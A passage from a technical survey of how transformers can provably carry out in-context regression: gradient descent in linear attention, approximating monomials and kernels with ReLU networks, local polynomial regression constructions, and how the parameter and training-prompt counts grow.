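zᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ a(Qzᵢ · Kzⱼ) Vzⱼ,

where Q, K and V are matrices of weights. In linear attention, a(u) = u. Most language models use softmax instead, which exponentiates the numbers Qzᵢ · Kzⱼ and divides them by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1. A layer with several heads adds several such sums, each with its own matrices.

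Least squares looks for the vector w that minimises (1/2n) Σⱼ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)². A gradient-descent step with step size η changes w to

w + (η/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, where rⱼ = yⱼ − w·xⱼ.

If w starts at 0, one gradient descent step gives the prediction (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ·x) at a new point x. A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if Q and K select the x part of each row and V selects y and multiplies it by η.

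For further steps, row j can store its residual rⱼ in place of yⱼ. A step then changes the residual of row i by −(η/n) Σⱼ rⱼ(xⱼ·xᵢ), which is the same attention sum with the opposite sign. The new point's row starts with 0 in this position and contains minus the current prediction after each layer. The layer has to leave out the new point's row because the sum runs over the examples only.

For example, take two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 3, and let η = 0.2. Least squares gives w = 1.6, so the prediction at x = 3 is 4.8. Successive attention layers give 2.4, 3.6 and 4.2, each halving the remaining gap to 4.8.

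Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, gave explicit weights with which a linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. They also showed that several layers can correct for curvature, which speeds up gradient descent when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. An attention layer can do this by replacing each x with x − (γ/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ·x)xⱼ, which shrinks the inputs most along the directions where they vary most. If the mean squares of the inputs along two directions are 1 and 0.1, then γ = 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and about 0.09. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the construction assumes linear regression tasks and rows that contain both x and y.

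Bai and colleagues extend the method to other loss functions. Every row stores a copy of w, and attention uses ReLU as its activation function. The gradient of a general loss is (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ′(w·xⱼ, yⱼ)xⱼ, where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. If ℓ′(s, y) is a weighted sum of terms ReLU(as + by + c), one head can compute each term, since Q supplies aw, b and c, and K supplies xⱼ, yⱼ and 1. The squared loss has ℓ′ = s − y = ReLU(s − y) − ReLU(y − s), so two heads give its gradient exactly. Each head can also exclude the new point's row by subtracting a constant there that makes the ReLU's input negative.

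If the loss is convex and each layer computes its gradient step with an error of at most ε, the total error after L layers is at most Lε. Earlier errors do not grow because a gradient step on a convex function never moves two points further apart, provided the step size is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature. The errors of the sequential product add up in the same way. For losses that are not convex, such as that of a two-layer neural network, Bai and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with L in general.

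For ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large w to least squares, they need at most three heads per layer and

⌈2κ ln(BₓB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1

layers to predict within ε. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss, Bₓ bounds the length of the inputs, and B_w is at least twice the length of the solution. With κ = 10 and BₓB_w = 10, an error of 0.001 takes 172 layers and an error of 10⁻⁶ takes 310. None of them needs a feed-forward layer.

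### Which products attention can supply

In linear attention, each term of the sum multiplies one entry of the row being updated by two entries of row j, one selected by K and one by V. A single layer can therefore compute sums such as Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ or Σⱼ xⱼ² exactly. The terms of Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ² have degree three in the entries of row j, so a single layer can compute this sum only if the row already contains xⱼ² or yⱼxⱼ.

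Attention can write xⱼ² into row j only if the row attends to itself alone. Otherwise the result is a sum that mixes the examples. A feed-forward layer doesn't mix examples, but with ReLU units it can only approximate the square.

This distinction matters when the estimator fits a curve. If each row contains all the monomials of x up to degree k, the attention layer described above performs gradient descent for polynomial regression unchanged. The feed-forward layers must first compute these monomials. To multiply two variables with an error of 10⁻⁶, the multiplication network with two squarings needs ten layers, and therefore ten transformer blocks.

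Gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two weighted sums, need only one block for the same step. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) study this combination in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*. With d variables, d(d + 1)/2 bilinear units compute all products of two variables exactly. Suppose that φ(x) lists these products together with the variables themselves and the constant 1, with suitable scaling. Then

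φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1 + x·x′)²,

and linear attention applied to φ predicts (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ(1 + xⱼ·x)². This is one gradient step for regression with a polynomial kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by a power of 1 + x·x′. For ten variables it takes 55 bilinear units. Without the feed-forward layer, one step from w = 0 would give a prediction linear in x, whatever the examples looked like.

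### Loss derivatives, thresholds and square roots

The other estimators that Bai and colleagues treat need functions of one or two variables instead of high-degree polynomials. In logistic regression, the derivative of the loss is ℓ′ = g(s) − y, where g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the attention heads approximate g by a sum of ReLUs. The number of heads in their theorem grows as ε⁻², up to logarithms, while the number of layers is again of order κ log(1/ε).

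The theorem uses far more heads than the problem needs. Bai and colleagues derive the count from a general result by Bach on functions of several variables, but g depends on s alone. On [−5, 5], joining points on the graph of g with 35 straight segments gives an error below 0.001. This takes fewer than 40 heads, including those for y, and the number grows only as ε^(−1/2). Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many heads, compared with 10,000 times as many under the theorem.

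The Lasso is a version of linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. After each gradient step, it moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount c and stops at zero:

ReLU(w − c) − ReLU(−w − c).

Two feed-forward units per coefficient compute this exactly. The transformer has two heads per layer, but the number of layers grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), because the theorem does not assume a lower bound on the curvature.

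A transformer can also choose between estimators. In a construction by Bai and colleagues, it runs K estimators on part of the examples, then uses three more layers to compare their errors on the rest and average the estimators whose errors are close to the smallest. In another construction, a layer with six heads tests whether all the labels are 0 or 1, so the transformer can switch between logistic and linear regression. The test is exact because it averages a piecewise linear function of each label y.

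Lin, Bai and Mei, in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), carry the approach over to reinforcement learning, where the examples are past actions and their rewards. They treat three algorithms: LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which choose among actions whose expected reward is linear in known features, and UCB-VI, which plans several steps ahead in a system with finitely many states. LinUCB gives an action with features x the score

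w·x + c√(x·A⁻¹x),

where w is the ridge regression estimate, A is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over past actions, and the second term rewards actions about which little is known. Gradient descent can supply w and also A⁻¹x, which minimises ½z·Az − x·z over z.

The remaining operation is the square root, which is neither a polynomial nor piecewise linear. By the integral formula for linear pieces, approximating √u on [0,1] with a small error ε takes about 1/(2√ε) pieces, which is more than x² needs. An error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 500 pieces. UCB-VI similarly needs one divided by the square root of a count, and Thompson sampling needs random draws whose covariance is a multiple of A⁻¹.

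### A spline basis and one attention layer

High-degree products are needed in nonparametric regression, where the unknown function is only assumed to be smooth. Its smoothness α is roughly the number of its bounded derivatives and need not be a whole number. The minimax rate is again n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, write the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, and the transformer estimates the weights from the prompt. A deep ReLU network first turns each input x into a list φ(x) of J basis functions. One linear attention layer then predicts

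(1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ φ(xⱼ)·Gφ(x),

where G is a J × J matrix of weights. This is a single gradient step with a matrix in place of the step size.

One step is enough because Kim and colleagues assume that the inputs of every prompt come from the same distribution. Least squares would multiply by the inverse of the matrix (1/n) Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ, which depends on the prompt. Under this assumption, the matrix is close to its average over prompts if n is large compared with J log J, so G can store an inverse of the average, with a small correction for the typical size of the weights.

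The basis consists of B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. The one-variable B-spline of degree m is

(1/m!) Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(m+1, j) ReLU(x − j)ᵐ, for j = 0, …, m + 1,

which is zero outside [0, m + 1]. In d variables, the network multiplies d of them together. It thus has to compute mth powers and then products of d factors, and for both it uses trees of Yarotsky's multiplication networks. Kim and colleagues take the size from a lemma by Suzuki (2019). To approximate one B-spline to within δ, the network has width 6dm(m + 2) + 2d and depth

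3 + 2⌈log₂(c/δ) + 5⌉⌈log₂ max(d, m)⌉,

where c depends only on d and m. The width provides six units for each of the m factors in d(m + 2) powers. With two variables, m = 4 and δ = 0.001, the depth is 139 and the width is 292.

The basis consists of J scaled and shifted copies of this spline on a grid, and J grows as the grid becomes finer. Approximating each scaled spline with error δ_J adds a term of order J²δ_J² to the squared error. This term must not exceed the error J^(−2α/d) that comes from using only J splines, so δ_J is of order J^(−1−α/d). The depth depends only on the logarithm of δ_J, so it is of order log J.

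With t training prompts, the expected squared error is at most of order

J^(−2α/d) + J log J/n + J² log J/t.

The first term is the approximation error, the second comes from estimating J weights from n examples, and the third comes from training. The first two balance when J is about n^(d/(2α+d)), which gives the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor if t is at least about nJ. For n = 10,000, α = 2 and d = 4, J is about 100, G has 10,000 entries, and training takes about a million prompts. These figures ignore constants, which can be large. For example, even the coarsest grid has 6⁴ = 1,296 splines of degree 4 in four variables.

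Basis functions made of polynomials are easier for the network to approximate. Kim and colleagues also consider an unknown basis whose functions have a lower smoothness τ. The network must then approximate general functions instead of splines, and the training term becomes J^(1+(α+d)/τ) log³J/t. With α = 2, d = 4 and τ = 1, the power of J rises from 2 to 7, and the number of prompts needed rises from about 10⁶ to about 10¹⁶. The error still falls at the faster rate for smoothness α, which would be impossible if the network had not learned the basis in training.

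### A weighted average computed exactly

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the value at x by averaging the yⱼ, with nearer examples weighted more:

Σⱼ e^(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h²) yⱼ / Σⱼ e^(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h²).

The number h, called the bandwidth, sets how far away an example can be and still count. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, compute this estimator exactly in five transformer blocks. They add n empty rows to the prompt, one for each example, and fill them step by step:

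1. The first block copies the new point x into every added row.
2. The second subtracts xⱼ from the jth added row, which then contains x − xⱼ.
3. In the third, each added row attends only to itself, which gives −‖x − xⱼ‖²/h².
4. The fourth copies yⱼ into the same row.
5. The fifth uses softmax attention, which exponentiates these numbers and divides by their sum, as the estimator requires.

The first four blocks use ReLU attention, which would set negative numbers to zero, so each head adds a large constant to its result. The feed-forward layers only subtract that constant, so no part of the construction approximates a polynomial.

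The drawback is the number of heads. Each head in the first four blocks writes one number into one row, and the first two blocks need a head for every coordinate of every example. For n examples with D coordinates each, the transformer has 2n(D + 1) + 1 heads. With 100 examples and two coordinates, that is 601 heads with about 88,000 weights.

The weights are also large. A head finds its row by comparing position codes, which are points on a quarter circle at equal angles. For a prompt with 2n + 1 rows, the inner product of two neighbouring codes is only about 0.3/n² below 1, so the weights must grow at least like n² for the head to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues' bound on the largest weight is of order D⁸n²/h⁸ for inputs and values between −1 and 1. With n = 100 and h = n^(−1/4), this is 10⁸ even without the factor D⁸.

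Approximate squares would avoid the heads that grow with n. Since

−‖x − xⱼ‖² = 2x·xⱼ − ‖xⱼ‖² − ‖x‖²,

and softmax does not change if the same number is subtracted from every exponent, the term ‖x‖² can be left out. A single softmax head can compute the rest from xⱼ and ‖xⱼ‖², provided that each row contains ‖xⱼ‖². The squaring network supplies this sum with three units per coordinate in each layer. For two coordinates in [0,1] and h = 0.1, eight folds change the prediction by less than 0.1 percent of the largest |yⱼ|. To keep this error fixed as h shrinks, the number of folds only has to grow with log(1/h).

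### What makes the networks grow with n

Ching and colleagues say that Kim and colleagues' transformer has on the order of n^(d/(2α+d)) parameters and Shen and colleagues' has on the order of n. The first figure is J, the number of basis functions, but the matrix G alone has J² entries. A full count therefore gives order n^(2d/(2α+d)), which exceeds n when d > 2α. Kim and colleagues suggest that a low-rank matrix could reduce the J² term.

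The table gives the powers of n for α = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of prompts is what each theorem requires for training to reach the minimax rate.

| d | Splines J | Entries of G | Heads, Shen and colleagues | Prompts, Kim and colleagues | Prompts, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
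| 10 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Much of the difference in the last two columns comes from the proofs. Shen and colleagues bound the training error by a multiple of 1/√t, while Kim and colleagues use a sharper bound that falls like 1/t. For a transformer with order n parameters, the sharper bound would require about n^(1+2α/(2α+d)) prompts, or n^1.5 instead of n³ for d = 2.

Kim and colleagues' construction grows because its grid of splines has to cover the whole cube before the prompt arrives, although at most (m + 1)ᵈ splines are nonzero at any one point. Yarotsky's network for smooth functions has the same inefficiency. Shen and colleagues' construction grows because it uses a separate head for each number it moves between rows.

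The Nadaraya–Watson estimator avoids the grid because its weights are centred on the new point. However, it treats the function as roughly constant near that point, and Shen and colleagues prove the minimax rate only for α ≤ 1. For inputs on a curved surface, their d is the dimension of the surface, which can be much smaller than D. Ching and colleagues instead use a local polynomial fit, which benefits from higher smoothness, and their transformer needs only on the order of log n parameters.

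## A transformer that computes local polynomial regression, 2026

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator averages the values of nearby examples, so it is inaccurate when the function slopes and the examples lie mostly on one side of the new point. Suppose the new point is at the left edge of the domain and the function near it is 1 + 2u, where u is the distance in bandwidths. Examples at u = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have the values 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. With weights (1 − u)², their average is 1.63, but the true value is 1. A straight line fitted to the same examples by weighted least squares gives exactly 1. Ching and colleagues construct a transformer that fits such a line, or a polynomial of higher degree, around each new point.

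### The local polynomial estimator

Let x be the new point and uⱼ = (xⱼ − x)/h the displacement of example j, measured in bandwidths. Let φ(u) list all monomials of degree at most k in the coordinates of u, starting with the constant 1 and with the factorials of the exponents in the denominators. In one variable with k = 2, φ(u) = (1, u, u²/2). The local polynomial estimator chooses the coefficients w that minimise

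1/(nhᵈ) · Σⱼ K(uⱼ) (yⱼ − w·φ(uⱼ))²

and predicts w₁, the value of the fitted polynomial at u = 0. Ching and colleagues clip this prediction to [−M, M], where M bounds the unknown functions. They choose

- the kernel K(u) = ReLU(1 − |u₁| − … − |u_d|)², which is zero for distant examples;
- the bandwidth h = n^(−1/(2α+d));
- the degree k = ⌈α⌉, the smoothness rounded up to a whole number.

With k = 0 the formula would reduce to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with this kernel.

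The bandwidth h is chosen to balance two errors. Over a window of width h, a polynomial fits a function of smoothness α with a squared error of order h^(2α). The window contains about nhᵈ examples, so noise adds a squared error of order 1/(nhᵈ). The chosen h makes both errors of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which is the minimax rate. Polynomials of degree ⌈α⌉ − 1 would be enough to reach this rate. The result assumes that the inputs have a density on [0,1]ᵈ bounded above and below by positive constants, and that the noise has mean zero and never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

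For d = 1, α = 2 and n = 1,000, there are three monomials and h is about 0.25. If the inputs are uniform, about 500 examples fall in the window. The rate n^(−4/5) is about 0.004, so a typical error is about 0.06, up to a constant.

### Three blocks for the kernel

The prompt's rows start with xⱼ, yⱼ and zeros for later results. A marker in the last column is 1 for the new point and 0 for the examples. Three blocks then compute the displacements and the square root of the kernel:

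1. The first feed-forward layer copies the new point x into spare columns of its own row, with one unit ReLU(z + marker − 1) for each coordinate z. The coordinates lie in [0,1], so this unit gives z in the new point's row and 0 in every other row.
2. The second attention layer adds up the spare columns over all rows and writes the sum into each example's row. Only one row is nonzero there, so the sum is x. The feed-forward layer then computes 1 − |u₁| − … − |u_d|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.
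3. The third feed-forward layer applies one more ReLU, which gives √K(uⱼ), and scales it by 1/√(nhᵈ). It also replaces the copy of x by the displacement uⱼ.

Every function here is piecewise linear, so the three blocks are exact. Ching and colleagues chose the kernel because its square root is piecewise linear.

They need the square root because a later attention layer will multiply pairs of entries from the same row. Let cⱼ = √(K(uⱼ)/(nhᵈ)), and suppose that row j contains

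aⱼ = cⱼφ(uⱼ) and bⱼ = cⱼyⱼ.

The quantity to minimise is then Σⱼ (bⱼ − w·aⱼ)², an ordinary least-squares problem.

The new point's row should not contribute to this sum. The published proof has a small error because it treats the weighted monomials in that row as nearly zero. The displacement there is 0, so the kernel is 1 and the constant monomial has weight 1/√(nhᵈ). The new point therefore counts as an extra example with y = 0, which pulls the prediction towards zero by an amount of order 1/(nhᵈ), or about 0.004 in the example. This is too small to affect the rate. Subtracting the marker inside the ReLU of the third block fixes the error by setting the weight to zero.

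### Monomials on a larger domain

Each entry of aⱼ is the product of cⱼ and at most k displacements. The feed-forward layers approximate these products with the sequential construction of Lu and colleagues. Their Proposition 4.1 covers only inputs in [0,1] and does not bound the weights. Ching and colleagues extend it in three lemmas.

By Lemma B.4, a ReLU network of width 9N + 1 and depth ℓ can approximate the product of two numbers in [−C, C] with error at most 24C²N^(−ℓ), and no weight or bias exceeds 32C²N. The error bound follows from setting b − a = 2C in the earlier bound 6(b − a)²N^(−ℓ).

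Lemma B.5 multiplies k factors in [−C, C] one after another. For C = 1, the proof follows that of Proposition 4.1, but each multiplication accepts inputs in [−1.1, 1.1]. The error of one multiplication is at most 24 × 1.21 × (N + 1)^(−7kℓ), which the lemma rounds up to 30(N + 1)^(−7kℓ). For larger C, the network divides every input by C and multiplies the output by Cᵏ. The result has

- width 9(N + 1) + 2k − 1,
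- depth 7kℓ(k − 1),
- error at most 30Cᵏ(k − 1)(N + 1)^(−7kℓ),
- weights and biases at most 3Cᵏ(40N + 40)².

The width contains 2k − 1 instead of k − 1 because the stored factors can now be negative, so the network carries each one with two units, as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The parameter bound contains a square because the last weighted sum of each multiplication network merges with the first weighted sum of the next, which multiplies their weights.

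Lemma B.6 adds one layer that repeats variables, so that the network can compute any monomial of degree at most k. This layer raises the parameter bound by a factor of k + 1.

Ching and colleagues apply Lemma B.6 to products of k + 1 factors. They choose N = 2 and ℓ of order log n, which makes the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/n. They take C = 2(M + 1)/h because the displacement of a distant example can be as large as 1/h. In the example with M = 1, C is about 16 and the parameter bound is about 7 × 10⁸.

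The network could avoid most of that by first clipping every displacement to [−1, 1], which ReLU units do exactly. The kernel is zero whenever a displacement exceeds 1 in absolute value, so no product would change. C could then be M + 1 for every n, and the parameter bound in the example would fall to about 1.4 × 10⁶.

The proof requires an error of order n⁻⁵ in the monomials, because later estimates multiply that error by about n². In the example, this takes 127 blocks, which bring the error below 4 × 10⁻¹². A gated feed-forward layer multiplies exactly, so two blocks would be enough for a product of three factors.

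### Removing the residual connection

Because a feed-forward layer adds its result to the row (a residual connection), a stack of blocks is not quite an ordinary deep network. Lemma B.3 cancels the added term with two more units per entry. If F is the layer that the construction needs, the feed-forward layer computes F(z) − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

z + F(z) − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = F(z).

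A network of width W therefore fits into feed-forward layers with 3W units.

The feed-forward width in the theorems is 6(m + 1)(14 + k) for m monomials. The network computes the m entries of aⱼ and the number bⱼ in parallel. Each of these m + 1 products needs 28 + 2k units, and the residual connection triples the total. For m = 3 and k = 2, the width is 4 × 32 × 3 = 384.

Each row has 2d + 2m + 5 entries, or 13 in the example. That is too few for the proof as written, because a deep network has to pass its intermediate results from block to block inside the row, and the four subnetworks together have 128 units per layer. Adding a fixed number of entries to each row solves this without changing how the network grows with n.

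### Solving the least-squares problem

As in Bai and colleagues' construction, every row stores a copy of w, which starts at 0, and each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. A single linear head is enough here. In every row, Q selects w and a constant. In row j, K selects aⱼ and bⱼ, and V selects aⱼ. The layer therefore adds

−2η Σⱼ (w·aⱼ − bⱼ) aⱼ

to each copy of w, where η is the step size. The feed-forward layers do nothing during these steps, and a final block copies w₁ into the output column.

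The convergence speed of gradient descent depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix A = Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ. Ching and colleagues prove that, with probability close to 1, these eigenvalues all lie between 1/C₀ and C₀ for some constant C₀ that does not depend on n. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step, so on the order of log n steps are enough. On the rare prompts where this bound fails, clipping limits the error.

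The eigenvalues stay bounded only because the monomials use uⱼ, the displacement measured in bandwidths. If they used xⱼ − x instead, the smallest eigenvalue would shrink in proportion to h^(2k), which is about 1/250 in the example, and gradient descent would need on the order of 250 times as many steps.

The proof uses ⌈4C₀² log n⌉ steps but does not give a value for C₀. For uniform inputs in the example, integrating over the window gives the average of A. The eigenvalues of this average lie between 0.0031 and 0.67 when x is well inside the interval, but the smallest is 0.00014 when x = 0. So C₀ is at least 7,000, and the formula gives more than a billion steps.

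Most of those steps are unnecessary. The proof uses the step size 1/(2C₀), but the largest eigenvalue is about 0.67, so η = 0.75 is safe. With this step size, reducing the error a thousandfold at the edge takes about 32,000 steps. The matrix V can also multiply the gradient by a fixed matrix, such as the inverse of the average A for interior points. This reduces the count at the edge to about 700, and a few steps are enough in the interior, where the product of the fixed matrix and A is close to the identity. Even so, 700 attention layers are far more than any language model in use has.

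### Weight size and training prompts

Theorem 3.1 combines these steps to show that, for every n, there is a transformer whose expected squared prediction error differs from that of the local polynomial estimator by at most C/n. The transformer has the widths above, at most ⌈C log(en)⌉ blocks and no weight above Cn², where the constant C depends on d, α, M and the bounds on the density of the inputs. It has on the order of log n parameters.

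This theorem shows that good weights exist. The number of training prompts needed to find them depends on how rich the class of transformers is, usually measured by its covering number. At scale δ, this is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within δ of one of them. If the covering number is small, the class contains few substantially different functions, so fewer prompts are enough to tell good ones from bad.

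The size of the weights enters as follows. Suppose the class has q parameters, each between −B and B, and that changing all of them by at most s changes the output by at most Λs. A grid with spacing about δ/Λ in each parameter then covers the class, and the logarithm of the covering number is at most about

q log(2BΛ/δ).

In a deep transformer, Λ is large because a change in an early layer passes through every later one, and each layer can amplify it by a power of B and n. With L blocks, log Λ is therefore of order L log(Bn). If δ is a power of 1/n, the logarithm of the covering number is of order qL log(Bn). For Ching and colleagues' class, q, L and log(Bn) are each of order log n, so this logarithm is of order log³ n.

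A weight bound that is a power of n thus increases the logarithm of the covering number by only a constant factor. Clipping the displacements would lower the power of n but not the order of this logarithm. If the construction needed weights of size eⁿ, log(Bn) would be of order n, and the logarithm of the covering number would grow at least like n log² n. The lemmas on products therefore have to track the size of the parameters.

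Theorem 3.2 concerns the transformer with the smallest average squared error on t training prompts. Its expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most twice that of the constructed transformer plus a term of order (log³ n + log n · log t)/t. If

t ≥ C n^(2α/(2α+d)) log³(en),

the total is at most of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)), the minimax rate, for every α > 0. In the running example, the right-hand side is about 124,000 prompts times C.

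The next table compares this construction with the two earlier ones for α = 1 and n = 1,000, with every unspecified constant set to 1 and the logarithms included. The second column is the minimax rate that all three are meant to reach.

| d | n^(−2/(2+d)) | Ching and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 49,000 | 69,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.03 | 16,000 | 220,000 | 7 × 10⁹ |
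| 4 | 0.10 | 4,900 | 690,000 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1,600 | 2.2 million | 7 × 10⁷ |

The last column uses the condition that Shen and colleagues state in their paper. Ching and colleagues attribute to them a requirement that is smaller by a factor of n. The numbers for Ching and colleagues fall as d grows because the statistical error also grows, which makes the target easier to reach. With one variable, their advantage over Kim and colleagues is small at this n, because log³(en) is about 494.

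The parameter count grows with log n instead of a power of n, but the constants again matter. One block in the example has 10,888 parameters, so the first 130 blocks, which come before gradient descent, have 1.4 million. By comparison, n^(d/(2α+d)), the order that Ching and colleagues give for Kim and colleagues' construction, is about 4. If we ignore that construction's constants, which are also large, its count exceeds 1.4 million only for n above 10³⁰. The count grows slowly because the transformer reads the function from the prompt and applies the same weights to every example. A network for ordinary regression has to store the function in its weights, so it needs more of them as the accuracy increases.

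Theorem 3.2 also assumes that training finds a transformer whose average error on the training prompts is within order n^(−2α/(2α+d)) of the smallest in the class. The architecture depends on the smoothness α through the degree k, so the designer has to know α in advance. The constructed weights contain 1/h and 1/√(nhᵈ), so they change with the length of the prompt, whereas a language model uses one set of weights for prompts of every length.

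### Softmax attention

The theorems use linear attention. With ReLU attention, two heads replace each linear one. Softmax is harder. Ching and colleagues use the same idea that lets smooth units square a number. If s is small and z₁, …, z_r are the scores that a row gives to the r rows, the jth softmax weight of sz₁, …, sz_r is

1/r + (s/r)(zⱼ − average of the z's) + an error of order s².

The term with zⱼ is the linear attention weight. The layer multiplies the result by r/s, which requires large weights. Two unwanted terms remain, one from the constant 1/r and the other from the average of the z's. The second is a product of sums over the rows, so the feed-forward layers have to approximate it with further multiplication networks.

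One softmax gradient step thus takes two attention layers followed by on the order of log n feed-forward layers, and the whole transformer has on the order of log² n layers instead of log n. If the covering number still depends on q, L and log(Bn) in the same way, its logarithm rises from log³ n to log⁵ n, as does the logarithmic factor in the number of prompts.

### The simulation

Ching and colleagues also trained a transformer with linear attention, 12 blocks, rows of 256 entries and feed-forward layers of 1,024 units. The tasks were functions of three variables built from random Fourier series, with α = 3, a noise level of 0.01 and between 15 and 35 examples per prompt. Training used 640 new prompts at each of 50,000 steps, or 32 million prompts in total, and took about 2.25 hours on one GPU. They compared the transformer with a local cubic fit that had a small penalty on large coefficients.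 For each prompt, they used cross-validation to choose the fit's bandwidth from ten values and its penalty from six.

On 100,000 test functions, the errors of both methods fell with n in a similar way, and the transformer was more accurate.

This agrees with the theory but does not test it closely. A cubic polynomial in three variables has 20 coefficients, so at n = 15 there are fewer examples than coefficients, and the fit depends heavily on the penalty. Over this range of n, the minimax rate n^(−2/3) changes by a factor of less than two. The transformer also had an advantage because it trained on the distribution of functions used in the tests, while the local cubic fit uses no information about that distribution. The trained network has only 12 blocks, which is much too few to carry out the construction in the proof.

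### Other constructions of 2026

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, compute the monomials in the attention layers instead. Like the construction of Shen and colleagues, theirs uses ReLU attention with position codes, which is exact but needs more heads as n grows. For one input variable, computing all powers up to degree k takes on the order of log k blocks, whatever the accuracy, and each block needs on the order of kn heads.

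They fit one polynomial to all the examples, not a separate one near each new point. Their final attention layer, like the one in Kim and colleagues' construction, uses one fixed matrix for all prompts, so the squared error has a term of order 1/n even though the examples contain no noise. An exact least-squares fit would recover a noise-free polynomial of degree k from any k + 1 distinct points. The constant in the 1/n term is large, so for uniform inputs on [−1,1], degree 4 and a coefficient vector of norm at most 1, the bound falls below 1 only for n above ten million.

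In the paper's experiments on polynomials of degree 4, transformers with a fixed number of heads scaled about as well as those whose number of heads grew with n, so the growing number of heads that the construction needs is probably unnecessary in practice. As the number of training prompts t increased, the error fell like 1/t, faster than the 1/√t in the paper's bound.

*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) also solves its regression problem iteratively, but approximates x², 1/x and x/(1 − x) with one wide ReLU layer each, by joining points on their graphs with straight segments. The number of segments, and so the width, grows like ε^(−1/2) as the error ε shrinks. The accuracy n⁻⁵ in Ching and colleagues' proof would require on the order of n^2.5 units, or about 30 million for n = 1,000, while their deep networks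 reach it at a fixed width.

A transformer can also be trained on the older task of learning a single function. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) studies this task with softmax attention. The rows of the prompt together form one input with d variables, rather than a list of examples, and training adjusts the weights to fit n examples of one function. The construction divides the cube into small cells and approximates the function on each by a Taylor polynomial, like the networks for smooth functions described earlier. The number of heads is proportional to the number of monomials in that polynomial. For a uniform error bound, it also grows by a factor of 3ᵈ, the same factor that taking a median over shifted copies in each variable would require.

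The squared error of the best-fitting transformer is of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)) log² n, which is again the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. But the network has of order n^(d/(2α+d)) parameters, nearly all in the feed-forward layers. For ten variables, α = 2 and n = 1,000, the number of parameters is about 140 times a constant.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, extend local polynomial regression to inputs that lie near several curved surfaces of different dimensions. The convergence rate depends on the dimension of each surface instead of the number of coordinates. For K surfaces with the same dimension d, the same smoothness α and equal shares of the n examples, the rate is (n/K)^(−2α/(2α+d)). The transformer first estimates the tangent plane of the surface at the new point and then fits a polynomial in the coordinates along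 that plane. It uses softmax attention, and its rows have extra entries for the intermediate results of the feed-forward layers.

The transformer's depth is still of order log n, but its width is a power of n, and the exponent can be very large. The transformer finds the tangent plane by comparing every candidate on a fixed grid of planes and curvatures. For a quadratic fit to surfaces in three-dimensional space, the bound on the grid size is of order n²³, or about 10⁶⁹ candidates for n = 1,000. The weights also include the dimension, smoothness and bandwidth for each surface, so the network does not have to infer them from the prompt.

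## Whether training finds these networks

The upper bounds in the previous sections guarantee that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the average error on a set of examples. For polynomials, the resulting network is usually much less accurate than the upper bounds show is possible. The lower bounds still apply to trained networks, since they hold for every choice of weights.

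### Training on x²

Fokina and Oseledets (2019), in *Growing axons*, trained Yarotsky's network for x² from random weights, with three units per layer and a connection from every unit to the output. The error stayed around 0.1. With Yarotsky's weights, each layer of the same network divides the error by four. The best straight line has a uniform error of 0.125 and a relative root-mean-square error of 0.17, so the trained network was hardly better than a straight line. Ordinary fully connected networks gave similar results when trained.

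### Counting the pieces of random and trained networks

A unit adds a break to the network's graph wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. In a random network, this sum usually has a moderate slope and a random offset, so it typically crosses zero only a few times on a bounded interval, whichever layer the unit is in. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, for a randomly initialized network, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. In their experiments, a whole line had about as many pieces as the network had units.

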